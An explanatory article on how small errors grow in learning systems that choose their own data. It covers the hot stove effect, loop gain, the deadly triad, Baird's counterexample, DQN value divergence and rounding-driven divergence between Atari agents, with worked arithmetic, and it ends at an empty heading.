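# Cascade amplification in learning systems that choose their own data

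## Learning from data that one's own estimates select

Some learning systems choose the data they learn from. A program that learns to play a video game receives only the screens that its own moves lead to. A recommender system learns only from clicks on the items it shows. In such a system, an error in the current estimates can change the next choice, which changes the next data, which change the estimates again. Cascade amplification is the growth of a small error through repeated cycles of this kind. Two training runs that differ at first by a rounding error or a single unlucky sample can end up with different behaviour and different data histories.

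The same cycle often shrinks an error instead. A system that overrates an option tends to try it, and the worse-than-expected results then lower its estimate.

### Estimate, choose, observe, update

In each cycle, the system chooses an option using its estimates of how good each one is. It observes the result of that option and usually learns nothing about what the others would have produced. It then moves its estimates towards what it observed, and the next cycle starts from the new estimates.

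Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards rather than labelled examples, has a standard vocabulary for these steps. The system is in a state (a chess position, say), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function is its learned estimate of the future reward that follows a state or an action. Designers usually multiply rewards by a discount factor, such as 0.9, for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. The action with the highest current estimate is the greedy action, and a greedy learner always takes it. Many practical learners take the greedy action most of the time but sometimes explore by taking a random one.

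The update itself is usually some version of one line of arithmetic:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

With a step size of 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the target. If the task ends after one choice, the target is the reward. In a longer task, the learner would not know the total reward until the end, so many methods instead use the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state as the target. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains the learner's other estimates is called bootstrapping. It lets learning start at once, but it also lets errors spread from one estimate to another. If the estimate for the next state is 0.1 too high and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is 0.09 too high. A step size of 0.5 then adds 0.045 of excess to the estimate for the earlier state, even if that estimate was correct and the reward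 was typical.

Learning also depends on whose choices produced the data. On-policy data come from the policy the system is currently learning. Off-policy data come from another policy, such as that of a human expert, a different program, or an older version of the same system whose experience was stored.

When a network trains on a fixed dataset, such as a million labelled photographs, an error in its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) affects the next update but not which photograph comes next. If the error leads the network to mistake wolves for dogs, it still receives pictures of wolves labelled "wolf". A system that selects its own data is not guaranteed to receive such contrary evidence, because its error may stop it from selecting that evidence.

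Training can still amplify small disturbances when the data are fixed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers up to a chosen moment, made a copy, nudged the copy's weights, and then trained both networks on the same images in the same order, with every other source of randomness held equal. They then measured the barrier between the two networks, which is how far the loss (the error score that training reduces) rises along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. Nudging a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small nudges had far less effect only half a per cent of the way through training, and past the halfway point a nudge had to be about a tenth as large as the network's initial weights to have any visible effect. Reordering the neurons to match did not lower the barrier, which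 suggests that the copies had not simply learned the same thing with their neurons in a different order.

So ordinary training can make two runs diverge even when the system chooses none of its data. When a system does choose its data, a gap between two runs is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the loop between its choices and its data caused the gap.

### Two uses of the word "divergence"

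Papers on learning systems use "divergence" for two different events, sometimes within a page of each other.

Run divergence, which Kwok and colleagues measured, is a growing difference between two training runs that at first differed only by one small change, called a perturbation. To observe it, one needs two runs and a measure of the distance between them, such as the gap between their weights or the share of situations in which they act differently.

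Value divergence happens within a single run, when the estimates grow without limit or go far beyond any reward the system could collect. If the reward at each step is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of any state is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An estimate of 50 is then wrong for any policy and environment, so one run is enough to detect the error.

Run divergence and value divergence can each occur without the other. Two game-playing programs can settle on different openings while all their estimates stay within a sensible range, which is run divergence without value divergence. Value divergence occurs alone when two identical copies are fed the same random numbers and their estimates explode in exactly the same way. In practice, value divergence often leads to run divergence, because such large errors are likely to reorder the options.

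### Loop gain

The simplest model of the loop keeps track of one number, the error e, and multiplies it by the same factor g in every cycle:

e(t+1) = g · e(t), and so e(t) = gᵗ · e(0)

The factor g is the loop gain. The error grows if g is above 1 and shrinks if g is below 1. At g = 1.1, an error of 0.001 passes 1 after 73 cycles, and an error a thousand times smaller, 0.000001, passes 1 after 145. An error that starts at e(0) takes ln(D/e(0)) / ln(g) cycles to reach a size D. Because this number depends only on the logarithm of the starting error, more precise arithmetic delays the growth by relatively few cycles. At g = 0.9, both errors lose nine tenths of their size within 22 cycles, so extra precision has little benefit.

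Real loops do not have a constant gain. The usual summary of a varying one comes from the study of chaotic systems such as the weather, and is called the Lyapunov exponent: the average logarithmic growth rate of a small difference. For a difference e it is

λ = (1/t) · ln( |e(t)| / |e(0)| ), over a long time and for a very small e(0)

With constant gain, λ is ln g, or about 0.095 for g = 1.1 and −0.105 for g = 0.9. With varying gain, λ is the average of the logarithms of the gains, which can be negative even when the average gain is above 1. For example, if the gain alternates between 1.5 and 0.6, the mean gain is 1.05, but the error shrinks toward zero because each pair of cycles multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

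Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, distinguished three regimes by the largest exponent. Above 0, nearby runs separate exponentially. At 0 they separate polynomially, for instance in proportion to the elapsed time. Below 0 the distance between them stays bounded. They also traced the gain to the curvature of the loss in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the slope of the loss. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, one step of size η multiplies a small difference between runs by |1 − ηh|. With η = 0.1, if the loss curves upwards like a bowl with h = 1, the gain is 0.9 and the two runs draw together. If it curves downwards like the top of a hill with h = −1, the gain is 1.1, because the runs move down slightly different slopes.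 The gain is also 1.1 in a very steep bowl with h = 21, because each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side.

Herrmann and colleagues tried to train small networks without chaos by removing the expanding directions, those with a local gain above 1, from each update. The networks, which were learning to read handwritten digits or recognise items of clothing, got stuck at much lower accuracy. Almost all the expanding directions were hilltop directions, and much of the future improvement seems to lie along those. If this also holds for larger networks, then learning requires some gain above 1. At the time, the method took too much computation to test on larger networks.

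The one-number model only partly describes a whole training run. Herrmann and colleagues found exponents that started above 0 and fell towards 0 during training, and perturbed copies kept drifting apart roughly linearly even after accuracy had levelled off. Kwok and colleagues, with a larger network, found no exponential growth in either the barrier or the distance between weights, and the curves for nudges of different sizes were so alike that they averaged them together. The two results may be compatible. An exponent describes the growth of a vanishingly small difference, but the differences in both experiments were finite, and a finite difference soon reaches regions where the two runs no longer meet similar slopes. The linear loop is therefore best used to model an error that is still small.

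### Two equal errors, one of them permanent

A second example involves almost no growth. A learner chooses between two options, A and B, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 per trial. Its starting estimates are correct, its step size is 0.5, and it always chooses the option with the higher estimate. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that B yields 0.5 every time and A yields 0.6 every time except the first.

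Suppose the first trial of A pays 0. The estimate for A falls to 0.6 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.3, so B, at 0.5, is now the greedy action. The learner takes B and receives 0.5, which matches its estimate, so the estimates don't change. It never tries A again, the estimate for A stays at 0.3, and the learner collects 0.1 less per trial, on average, than it would by taking A.

Suppose instead that the first trial gives a reward of 1.2. The estimate for A rises to 0.9, A remains the greedy action, and the learner keeps taking it. Each later trial gives a reward of 0.6 and halves the remaining error.

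| Choice | Estimate for A after a first reward of 0 | Estimate for A after a first reward of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 (learner takes B) | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.3 (learner takes B) | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.3 (learner takes B) | 0.6375 |
| 5 | 0.3 (learner takes B) | 0.61875 |

The unlucky reward and the lucky one both miss the average by 0.6 and leave errors of 0.3, but only the underestimate lasts, because acting on it produces no data about A. Acting on the overestimate produces data that lower it, a damping effect known as corrective feedback.

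The asymmetry comes entirely from the learner's choices, which determine the payoffs it sees, and not from the update rule. The update has a gain of 0.5 in both directions, well below 1. If the learner had seen both payoffs every round, as it would with a fixed dataset, the underestimate would have halved each round, just as the overestimate did.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. They argued that what looks like a preference for safety in people and organisations can result from learning from success, which is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the image to Mark Twain's cat, which, having jumped on a hot stove, will not jump on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. The book chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates the bias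 with restaurants. People return to a restaurant they liked, and so find out whether the good first meal was a fluke, but they stay away if the first meal was bad.

The arithmetic above leaves out noise, which makes the learner look better than it is. If A gives a reward of either 0 or 1.2 on every trial, with equal odds, its average is still 0.6. The estimate for A can then never reach 1.2, and two zeros in a row will always bring it below 0.3, whatever rewards came before. Two zeros in a row will eventually occur, so the greedy learner is certain to abandon the better option. With these numbers, it does so after an average of 8/3 trials of A. Further trials of A correct an overestimate, but they can also produce the low rewards that lead the learner to abandon A.

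The bias also arises when learners merely take fewer samples of an option that looks bad, instead of avoiding it completely, as Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his illustration, payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and finally averages them all. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up below the true mean. On average, ten more draws shrink a first average of +1 to 2/12, or about 0.17, whereas one more draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3. Denrell proved that the bias holds for any payoff distribution and any rule under which a better first impression leads to a larger second sample, and also for the constant-step-size update used in the example of A and B. If the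 rule is reversed, so that bad impressions lead to more sampling, the bias becomes positive.

A more sophisticated learner can allow for the problem up to a point. Denrell also examined Bayesian learners, who start from a correct prior distribution over an option's possible value and weigh every sample properly. Averaged over all such learners, their final estimates show no bias. But when payoffs and prior are both bell-shaped, more than half of the learners still finish below the prior mean, and a minority of larger overestimates offsets their shortfall. The bias in plain averages disappears as samples accumulate, provided that the learner keeps sampling, which the greedy learner in the example does not do.

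Exploration repairs that failure. If the learner picks at random one time in ten, it will try A about once in twenty choices even while B has the higher estimate. If A yields its average reward each time, two such trials raise its estimate from 0.3 to 0.45 and then to 0.525, which puts A back in front after about forty choices. Slower updating also helps. With a step size of 0.1, a first reward of 0 lowers the estimate for A only to 0.54, still above B, and a second lowers it to 0.486. Denrell and March reached the same conclusion for organisations and added that the protection has a drawback, since a learner that is slow to give up on good options is also slow to give up on bad ones.

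### Size and sign

The linear loop and the greedy learner turn a small error into a lasting difference in different ways. In magnitude-driven divergence, each cycle multiplies the error itself, so its initial size determines how soon it matters. The linear loop at g = 1.1 is a pure example. In direction-driven divergence, a small error changes which option the system chooses or which way its learning moves, and the resulting data create the gap. The greedy learner that gives up on A is a pure example. These two terms and "cascade amplification" are working labels, not standard vocabulary. The literature has only scattered names for parts of the subject, such as the "cascading effect" that one team reported in game-playing agents.

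The distinction matters because loop gain predicts only the magnitude-driven kind. The greedy learner's update has a gain of 0.5, which implies a quick recovery from any error. The learner does recover quickly from the overestimate, but it never corrects the underestimate.

To tell the two apart, vary the size and the sign of the perturbation and see which one the outcome follows.

In the linear loop at g = 1.1, the error takes about 24 more cycles to pass 1 for every tenfold reduction in its starting size. The sign of the starting error affects only the direction of growth, so an error of −0.001 passes −1 after 73 cycles, just as an error of 0.001 passes 1.

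The greedy learner behaves in the opposite way. It abandons A only if an error lowers its estimate for A by more than the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best estimates, which here is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A first reward of 0.42 lowers the estimate for A to 0.51, which is still the highest, and the error fades. A first reward of 0.38 lowers it to 0.49, and the learner never returns to A. A first reward of 0 leads to the same later choices and the same loss of 0.1 per trial. If the error is positive, as with a first reward of 0.82 or 1.2, the learner stays with A. The size of a negative error therefore matters only in whether it exceeds the action gap. A careful test needs perturbations both smaller and larger than the gap, or it may mistake a threshold for a smooth effect of size.

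A perturbation to a network with millions of weights can point in many directions, not just up or down. Kwok and colleagues varied the size, direction and timing of perturbations separately, which makes their procedure a good template. They compared perturbations along the path of an ordinary training step with perturbations in random directions. At the start of training, even tiny perturbations of both kinds produced high barriers, so whether the runs separated depended more on the state of the network than on the size or direction of the perturbation. Direction might still have determined where each run ended up, because a barrier shows only that two networks reached different places, not which place each one reached. Testing this would require repeating the same perturbation many times with small variations and checking whether the runs end up in the same place.

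When the system selects its own data, the experimenter can still use the same random numbers and environment in both runs of such an experiment. But forcing both runs to use the same data would stop the system's estimates from affecting which data it selects, and would remove a difference between the runs that the experiment is meant to measure.

Many real cases will be mixtures, in which an error grows until it changes a choice. Suppose, for options A and B, that a fault in the loop, such as an estimate feeding back into its own target, multiplies the error in the estimate for A by 1.1 each cycle. An error of −0.000001 needs 121 cycles to exceed the action gap of 0.1, whereas an error of −0.001 needs only 49. Until then the two runs make the same choices, so an observer who watches only behaviour cannot tell them apart. Then the greedy action switches to B in the perturbed run. The error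 in the estimate for A may stop growing at that point, because the learner no longer updates it, but the runs now separate faster than before because one is gathering data about A and the other about B. An error of +0.000001 grows at the same rate but never changes a choice, because it only puts A further ahead.

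## A value estimate that grows without limit

The last example assumed a fault in which an estimate feeds back into its own target. Ordinary value learning can develop this fault when two estimates share a weight and the learner updates one of them much more often than the other.

The smallest case has two states, one weight w and no rewards. The first state always leads to the second, and the task then ends. The learner values the first state at w and the second at 2w, as it would if it judged states by a single feature that was twice as large in the second. Both true values are 0, so w = 0 is correct.

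Because the estimates share a weight, the learner has to update the weight rather than the estimates. It multiplies the usual correction by the amount that the estimate changes per unit of weight, which is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second. With step size α and discount factor γ, the new weight is

after an update at the first state: w + α(γ · 2w − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] · w

after an update at the second state: w + 2α(0 − 2w) = (1 − 4α) · w

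With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an update at the first state multiplies w by 1.098 and an update at the second multiplies it by 0.6. Updates at the first state keep raising w because the estimate there, w, is below its target, 1.98w, and each increase in w raises the target by almost twice as much. After a hundred updates at the first state alone, w grows from 1 to about 11,500.

| Updates at the second state for every ten at the first | Factor by which all of them together multiply w |
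|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.015 |

For small steps, growth and shrinkage balance when the second state gets (2γ − 1)/4 = 0.245 updates for each update of the first. With fewer, w grows. Because the shrinking updates compound more strongly than the growing ones, larger steps lower the threshold, to 0.239 at α = 0.01 and 0.183 at α = 0.1. This is why two updates in ten are enough to stop the growth in the table.

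The loop gain therefore depends on the data. A learner that goes through the task repeatedly updates both states equally often. Each pass multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6 = 0.66, so w falls below a hundredth of its starting value within 12 passes. This feedback is corrective because the learner visits the state it overrates most and finds no reward there. Now suppose that w and 2w are the estimates for one action in each state, and that the data come from an older policy that took that action only one time in ten in the second state. The learner then gets one update at the second state for every ten at the first, and w grows by an average of about 4 per cent with each update at the first state.

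This is magnitude-driven divergence. Any gap between two runs on the same data grows by the same factor as w, so value divergence and run divergence occur together.

### Baird's star and the guarantee for on-policy data

The best-known example of such growth comes from *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as a star of six states, in which five outer states each lead to a hub and the hub leads back to itself. Every reward is 0. Each state's value estimate combines a weight shared by all the states with a weight specific to that state. The estimator can represent the correct values exactly if all the weights are 0. Training uses each of the six transitions equally often.

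With γ = 0.9, an estimate of 10 for the hub and an estimate of 1 for each outer state, the target is 9 everywhere. Each outer estimate is 8 below its target, and the hub's is 1 above. In one pass, five errors of 8 push the shared weight up and one error of 1 pushes it down. The weight rises, the hub's estimate rises with it, and the next pass starts with the same imbalance. On-policy data would prevent this, because the process reaches the hub after one step and never leaves, so nearly all the updates would push the weight down. More data in the same equal proportions would not help. Rawat contrasts this with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and a larger dataset is a remedy.

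Temporal-difference learning is the standard name for bootstrapped updates like those above. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the weights converge with probability 1 if the policy stays fixed, the estimates are weighted sums of given features, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the data are on-policy states from one endless run of the process. The condition on the data is hard to relax. If states are sampled at frequencies that differ from the process's long-run frequencies, one-step temporal-difference learning diverges for some linear estimator and some process with the same long-run frequencies.

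Convergence doesn't imply accuracy. With one-step bootstrapping, their bound allows the final error to be as much as 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best available fit, or 100 times at γ = 0.99.

The sampling frequencies matter because learning combines two operations, computing new targets and fitting the estimator to them. Rawat explains that computing targets shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its size, provided that the distance weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Fitting with the same weights never increases that distance, but fitting with different weights can. If fitting multiplies the distance by more than 1/γ, it can outweigh the shrinkage. At γ = 0.99, that is an increase of only about 1 per cent.

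The two-state example shows the same thing without any step size. Suppose the learner computes both targets, 1.98w and 0, and then refits w completely, weighting the second state ρ times as much as the first. The best fit is 1.98w/(1 + 4ρ), which exceeds w whenever ρ is below 0.245. It is 0.396w if the states count equally and 1.98w if only the first counts.

### The deadly triad

This growth comes from combining function approximation (estimates that share weights), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, named this combination the deadly triad. In the two-state example, removing any one of the three stops the growth.

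Without function approximation, each state has its own stored estimate. If the learner never updates the second state, the estimate for the first climbs to 0.99 times the estimate for the second and stops there, wrong but bounded. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) recounts that Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning, a widely used off-policy method, converges when every state-action pair has a separate entry. Without bootstrapping, the target for the first state is the reward actually collected, which is 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9. Without off-policy data, both states get equal numbers of updates and w shrinks by a third per pass.

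Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are all hard to give up. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so a program cannot store a value for each and must approximate them. Bootstrapping lets the program start learning before an episode ends. Off-policy learning lets it reuse old data and explore while learning about a policy that doesn't explore.

Another solution is to keep all three and change the update. The standard update treats the target as a fixed number, although the target also depends on w. If the learner took the slope of the squared error with both the estimate and the target varying with w, each update at the first state would multiply w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.98² ≈ 0.904, and w would shrink whatever the data. But when the next state is random, computing the true slope requires two independent samples of what follows the same action in the same state, and a learner going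 through its environment once rarely gets both. Later "gradient" versions of temporal-difference learning avoid this problem, and *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) credits them with removing the divergence on Baird's star. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) observed that such remedies had mostly not been extended to neural networks and that few practitioners used them.

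### When the policy follows the estimates

The guarantee for on-policy data assumes a fixed policy. A learner that acts on its estimates changes its policy as the estimates change, so the frequencies that the proof relies on also change. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found an estimator that diverges on on-policy data even when the policy is fixed. The estimator is smooth but not linear in its weights. They called it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could also diverge.

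Fairbank and Alonso (2012), in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, built examples in which the policy is always greedy. An agent starts at position 0 and makes two moves of any size. Its penalty is the square of its final position plus 0.01 times the square of each move, so the best plan is to stay still. The value function has a few adjustable weights that determine the greedy moves, and those moves determine the positions where the next data are collected.

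For a family of methods that learn the slope of the value function rather than its height, Fairbank and Alonso proved divergence by reducing the whole cycle to a linear system in two weights. In one case the weights spiral outward from near 0. The growth rate they derived implies a tenfold increase about every 51,000 updates at the step size they used, one millionth. They then ran more familiar methods with the same settings and a little random noise in the moves, and these diverged too. One of them, TD(1), does not bootstrap, because its target is the total reward that the agent actually collected. Its errors feed back through the agent's choice of moves instead of through the target. Divergence therefore requires all three parts of the triad when the policy is fixed, but not when the policy follows the estimates.

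Not all of these failures involved unlimited growth. In the run with one-step bootstrapping, the weights left the area around the right answer and ended up circling in a closed loop. This is consistent with an earlier result. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that for two popular methods, one of them used in a well-known backgammon program, the weights may oscillate but must end in a bounded region. Without the random noise, the methods in Fairbank and Alonso's experiment settled on an inferior policy. The examples are artificial. The two researchers said they often met failures with neural networks in practice, but those are harder to analyse or replicate.

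### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

The growth starts from an error, and Q-learning produces errors regularly. It estimates the value of each action in each state, and updates each estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. If the estimates are noisy, that highest estimate is often above the action's true value.

Suppose that two actions are both worth 0 and that each estimate is +1 or −1 with equal odds. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is +1 three times in four, so the average maximum is 0.5. With ten actions it is 0.998. Bootstrapping then passes the excess from state to state. If every target is too high by 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the estimates settle as much as 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 too high. This source alone produces a bounded error, but a loop with a gain above 1 amplifies that error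 on each pass.

Double estimation removes much of the bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. In the two-action example, if the two sets have independent errors, the second set's estimate for the chosen action averages 0, the correct value. Real learners seldom have fully independent errors, so some bias usually remains.

A target network keeps the target from moving every time the estimate does. It is an old copy of the learner's network, which the learner uses to compute all targets and replaces only occasionally. In the two-state example, updates at the first state then pull w towards 1.98 times the copy's frozen weight. w still diverges, but more slowly. If the learner replaces the copy every ten updates, a hundred updates multiply w by about 139, compared with 11,500 without a copy.

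### What happened in deep Q-networks

The deep Q-network (DQN), a program DeepMind researchers published in 2013 and 2015, learned to play many Atari video games, although by these arguments it should have been in trouble. It had all three parts of the triad: a neural network, bootstrapped targets and a memory of old experience from which it drew its training data.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how close such programs came to divergence. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, running each of 336 combinations of settings three times per game, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. They varied the type of target, the number of real rewards counted before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network, and how heavily training sampled surprising memories. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate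 beyond that limit soft divergence.

Soft divergence was common, occurring in 61 per cent of runs with plain Q-learning targets, and estimates often rose quickly to more than a million. But they usually fell back below 100, and no run produced the numerical overflow that van Hasselt and colleagues used as their sign of unbounded growth. They saw the same rise and recovery in a version of the two-state example with one extra adjustable parameter, where the values first seemed to diverge and then settled at 0. So the extra flexibility of a network may help it to recover. The training method, Adam, may also have helped, because it keeps each weight's step roughly the same size whether the error is large or small, which makes it hard for weights to keep growing exponentially. The experiment did not test that explanation, and a run of limited length cannot show that values would have stayed bounded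 forever.

A comparison of four types of target showed that the target network and double estimation each reduced soft divergence, but that even together they did not eliminate it. One version chose the action with the old copy of the network but took its value from the current network, which gives double estimation without a frozen target value. This cut soft divergence from 61 to 33 per cent. The two versions that took the value from the old copy did best. One of these, the standard form of double Q-learning, chose the action with the current network and had a rate of about 10 per cent across network sizes.

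The other settings mostly behaved as the theory of the triad suggests. With plain Q-learning, waiting for ten rewards before bootstrapping reduced soft divergence from 94 to 21 per cent. Favouring surprising memories more strongly, which moves the data further from those of the current policy, raised it from 52 to 77 per cent. That effect depends on the problem. In the two-state example, the error at the second state is about twice that at the first, so the same rule would favour the second state and make w shrink. Larger networks played better than small ones, but with plain Q-learning they also soft-diverged more often, 67 against 53 per cent. This was unexpected, because larger networks should keep states apart better and behave more like a table.

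Runs with impossible values tended to score badly, but some Q-learning runs with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues took this to mean that the estimates were inflated but still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. An agent whose estimates in a state are all ten times too high still makes the same greedy choice there and collects the same data.

### More updates for each new observation

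The DQN variants made one update for every four actions. Later programs, designed to learn from little experience, make several updates per action. This ratio matters for the loop because corrections come from new data. In the two-state example with α = 0.1, one update at the second state cancels up to five at the first. If the learner makes ten updates at the first state before each correction, w grows by half every round.

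*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) treats value divergence as a central problem in this setting and proposes normalising the features that the network feeds into its last layer. Those features form a vector, or list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a value. Dividing the vector by its length keeps its direction and discards its scale, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The value then cannot exceed the length of the last layer's weight vector, so earlier layers can no longer inflate it by making the features larger.

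The two-state example is an extreme case, because its features, 1 and 2, differ only in scale. After normalisation both are 1 and both states have the value w. An update at the first state multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.99 − 1) = 0.999, and one at the second multiplies it by 0.9, so no choice of data makes w grow. However, the learner can no longer value the two states differently. A real network's features can also differ in direction, so normalisation removes much less of its ability to tell states apart.

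Value estimates can still diverge under normalisation, because the last layer's weights can grow. In a small version of Baird's star, the hub has features (1, 0) and two outer states have (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), all of length 1. If the weights are (1, 0), the hub has the value 1 and the outer states 0.5, while their target is 0.99. The outer states' updates both increase the first weight, and the hub's own update, which decreases it, is about fifty times smaller than their sum. With equal sampling and α = 0.1, the first weight grows by nearly 5 per cent per pass. Normalising the features therefore prevents growth through their scale, but not the growth that Baird found, which comes from the mix of data.

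### Reinforcement with a ceiling

A loop can also inflate a value greatly without a gain above 1. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Suppose an agent moves left and receives a positive reward. Training raises the estimated value of moving left in that state. Because the next screen looks almost the same, the network also raises its estimate for moving left there, so moving left is more likely to be the highest-valued action in that next state. The training target for the original action then contains an inflated copy of that action's own estimate.

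Chen and colleagues idealise this as repeated training on a single transition, in which the next state's estimate always equals the current one. Each cycle replaces the value Q with r + γQ, where r is the reward, so Q approaches r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for r = 1 and γ = 0.99. If the reward comes only once and nothing follows it, the correct value is 1, so the estimate can approach 100 times the correct value while remaining bounded. The error has a gain of 0.99 and would fade on its own, but each cycle adds the reward again. The estimate gets halfway to its limit in about 69 cycles.

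The ceiling depends on the two estimates being equal. If the network's estimate for the next state were twice that for the current one, as in the example with w and 2w, the cycle would be r + 1.98Q, which has no ceiling. The ceiling therefore applies to one kind of generalisation and does not guarantee that Q-learning is stable.

The direct evidence for the mechanism is limited. In the game *Alien*, Chen and colleagues counted how often the agent rated the action it had just taken as the best one in the next state, and found a strong bias towards repeating it. But the same move is often best in consecutive frames of a game anyway, so this result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it.

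Their remedy, controlled bootstrapping, prevents the target from using the same action again after a positive reward. It also uses one network to choose the action and another to value it, and caps the target by the returns along greedy trajectories. The ban on repeating actions can make a target too low when repeating the action is best. When Chen and colleagues removed only the ban in four games, results were clearly worse in *Alien*, where rewards are frequent, and similar or slightly better in the other three. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with limited experience, where a score of 1 is human level, the full program had a higher median than its strongest competitor (1.045 against 0.917) but a lower mean (1.799 against 2.247). The program also combined several networks and reset weights that had grown out of proportion, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of controlled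 bootstrapping alone.

The same analysis also covers a form of direction-driven divergence, which can occur without inflated values because noise in estimates that are right on average can exceed a small action gap.

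## Identical game-playing agents separated by rounding error

An error smaller than any unlucky reward can tip a choice. Computers round the numbers they store, and a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for training networks, can round differently in two runs of the same program. It splits a long sum among many small processors and may add their partial results in a different order each time. The order matters because the GPU rounds after every addition. To four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and so does adding another 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. In the 32-bit numbers common in network training, a single rounding changes a result by less than one part in ten million.

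*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) measured how far such differences could make otherwise identical agents diverge.

### One source of randomness at a time

The agents were deep Q-networks learning the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. Training such an agent involves several sources of randomness. The program starts with random weights, makes random moves to explore, and trains on small random batches from its memory of past play. The game can be random too. In one version, with "sticky actions", the game ignores the chosen move a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one. GPU rounding is the only source outside the algorithm and the game.

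Nagarajan and colleagues gave each kind of random draw its own generator, so that they could repeat one sequence exactly while changing another. They also switched the GPU to a mode that always rounds the same way. They trained six groups of five agents for 20 million steps each. In one group they controlled every source of randomness, and in each of the others they left a single source free. Every 250,000 steps they tested each agent on 100 games in which it always took the greedy action. In five of the groups these games started from 100 fixed openings of 55 to 95 moves, the same for every agent, so any difference in score had to come from the networks.

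| Source left free | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Training batches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.69% |
| GPU rounding | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.41% |
| Exploratory moves | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.85% |
| The game (sticky actions) | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.65% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.61% |

The five fully controlled runs were identical throughout. Rounding alone produced a spread of 12.41 per cent, a little over a quarter of the spread from different starting weights.

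Even with full control, runs repeated exactly only on the same machine. On a second computer with a different GPU, operating system and software versions, the same program also repeated itself exactly, but its learning curve matched the first computer's only at the very beginning.

### From a rounding difference to a different move

The agents in the rounding group had the same experiences for tens of thousands of steps, although their weights could differ in the last digits almost from the start. One reason is that the network had little influence on early play. The probability of a random move fell steadily from 100 to 10 per cent over the first million frames. After 50,000 frames it was still 95.5 per cent, and the network had chosen only about 2 per cent of the moves so far. The agents shared a generator for exploration, so they made the same random moves at the same steps.

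The greedy moves also agreed at first, because a rounding difference rarely exceeds the action gap. If the action gaps in the states an agent visits are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and rounding has raised the value of the second-best action by 0.0000001 relative to the best, one greedy choice in a million changes. Once training has enlarged the difference to 0.0001, one in a thousand changes. The first changed move therefore tends to occur in a state with an unusually small gap, long before the difference reaches the size of a typical gap.

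After that move, the runs diverge even though they share the same random numbers. With the paddle in a different place, the ball soon bounces differently. The exploration generator still produces the same random moves at the same steps, but the agents now make them in different positions. The batch generator still picks the same places in memory, say the 12,345th entry, but those places contain different experiences. Training on different experiences makes the two agents' weights differ by much more than rounding does, which leads to more differences in their moves.

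Nagarajan and colleagues called this the cascading effect, where small differences influence the policy and the policy then produces further differences. It is a real example of the mixed case described earlier, in which an error grows until it changes a choice. In the sticky-actions group, the growth stage was nearly absent. The game itself sent the agents to different states almost immediately, so their shared seeds for exploration and batches no longer helped.

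### One game and five runs

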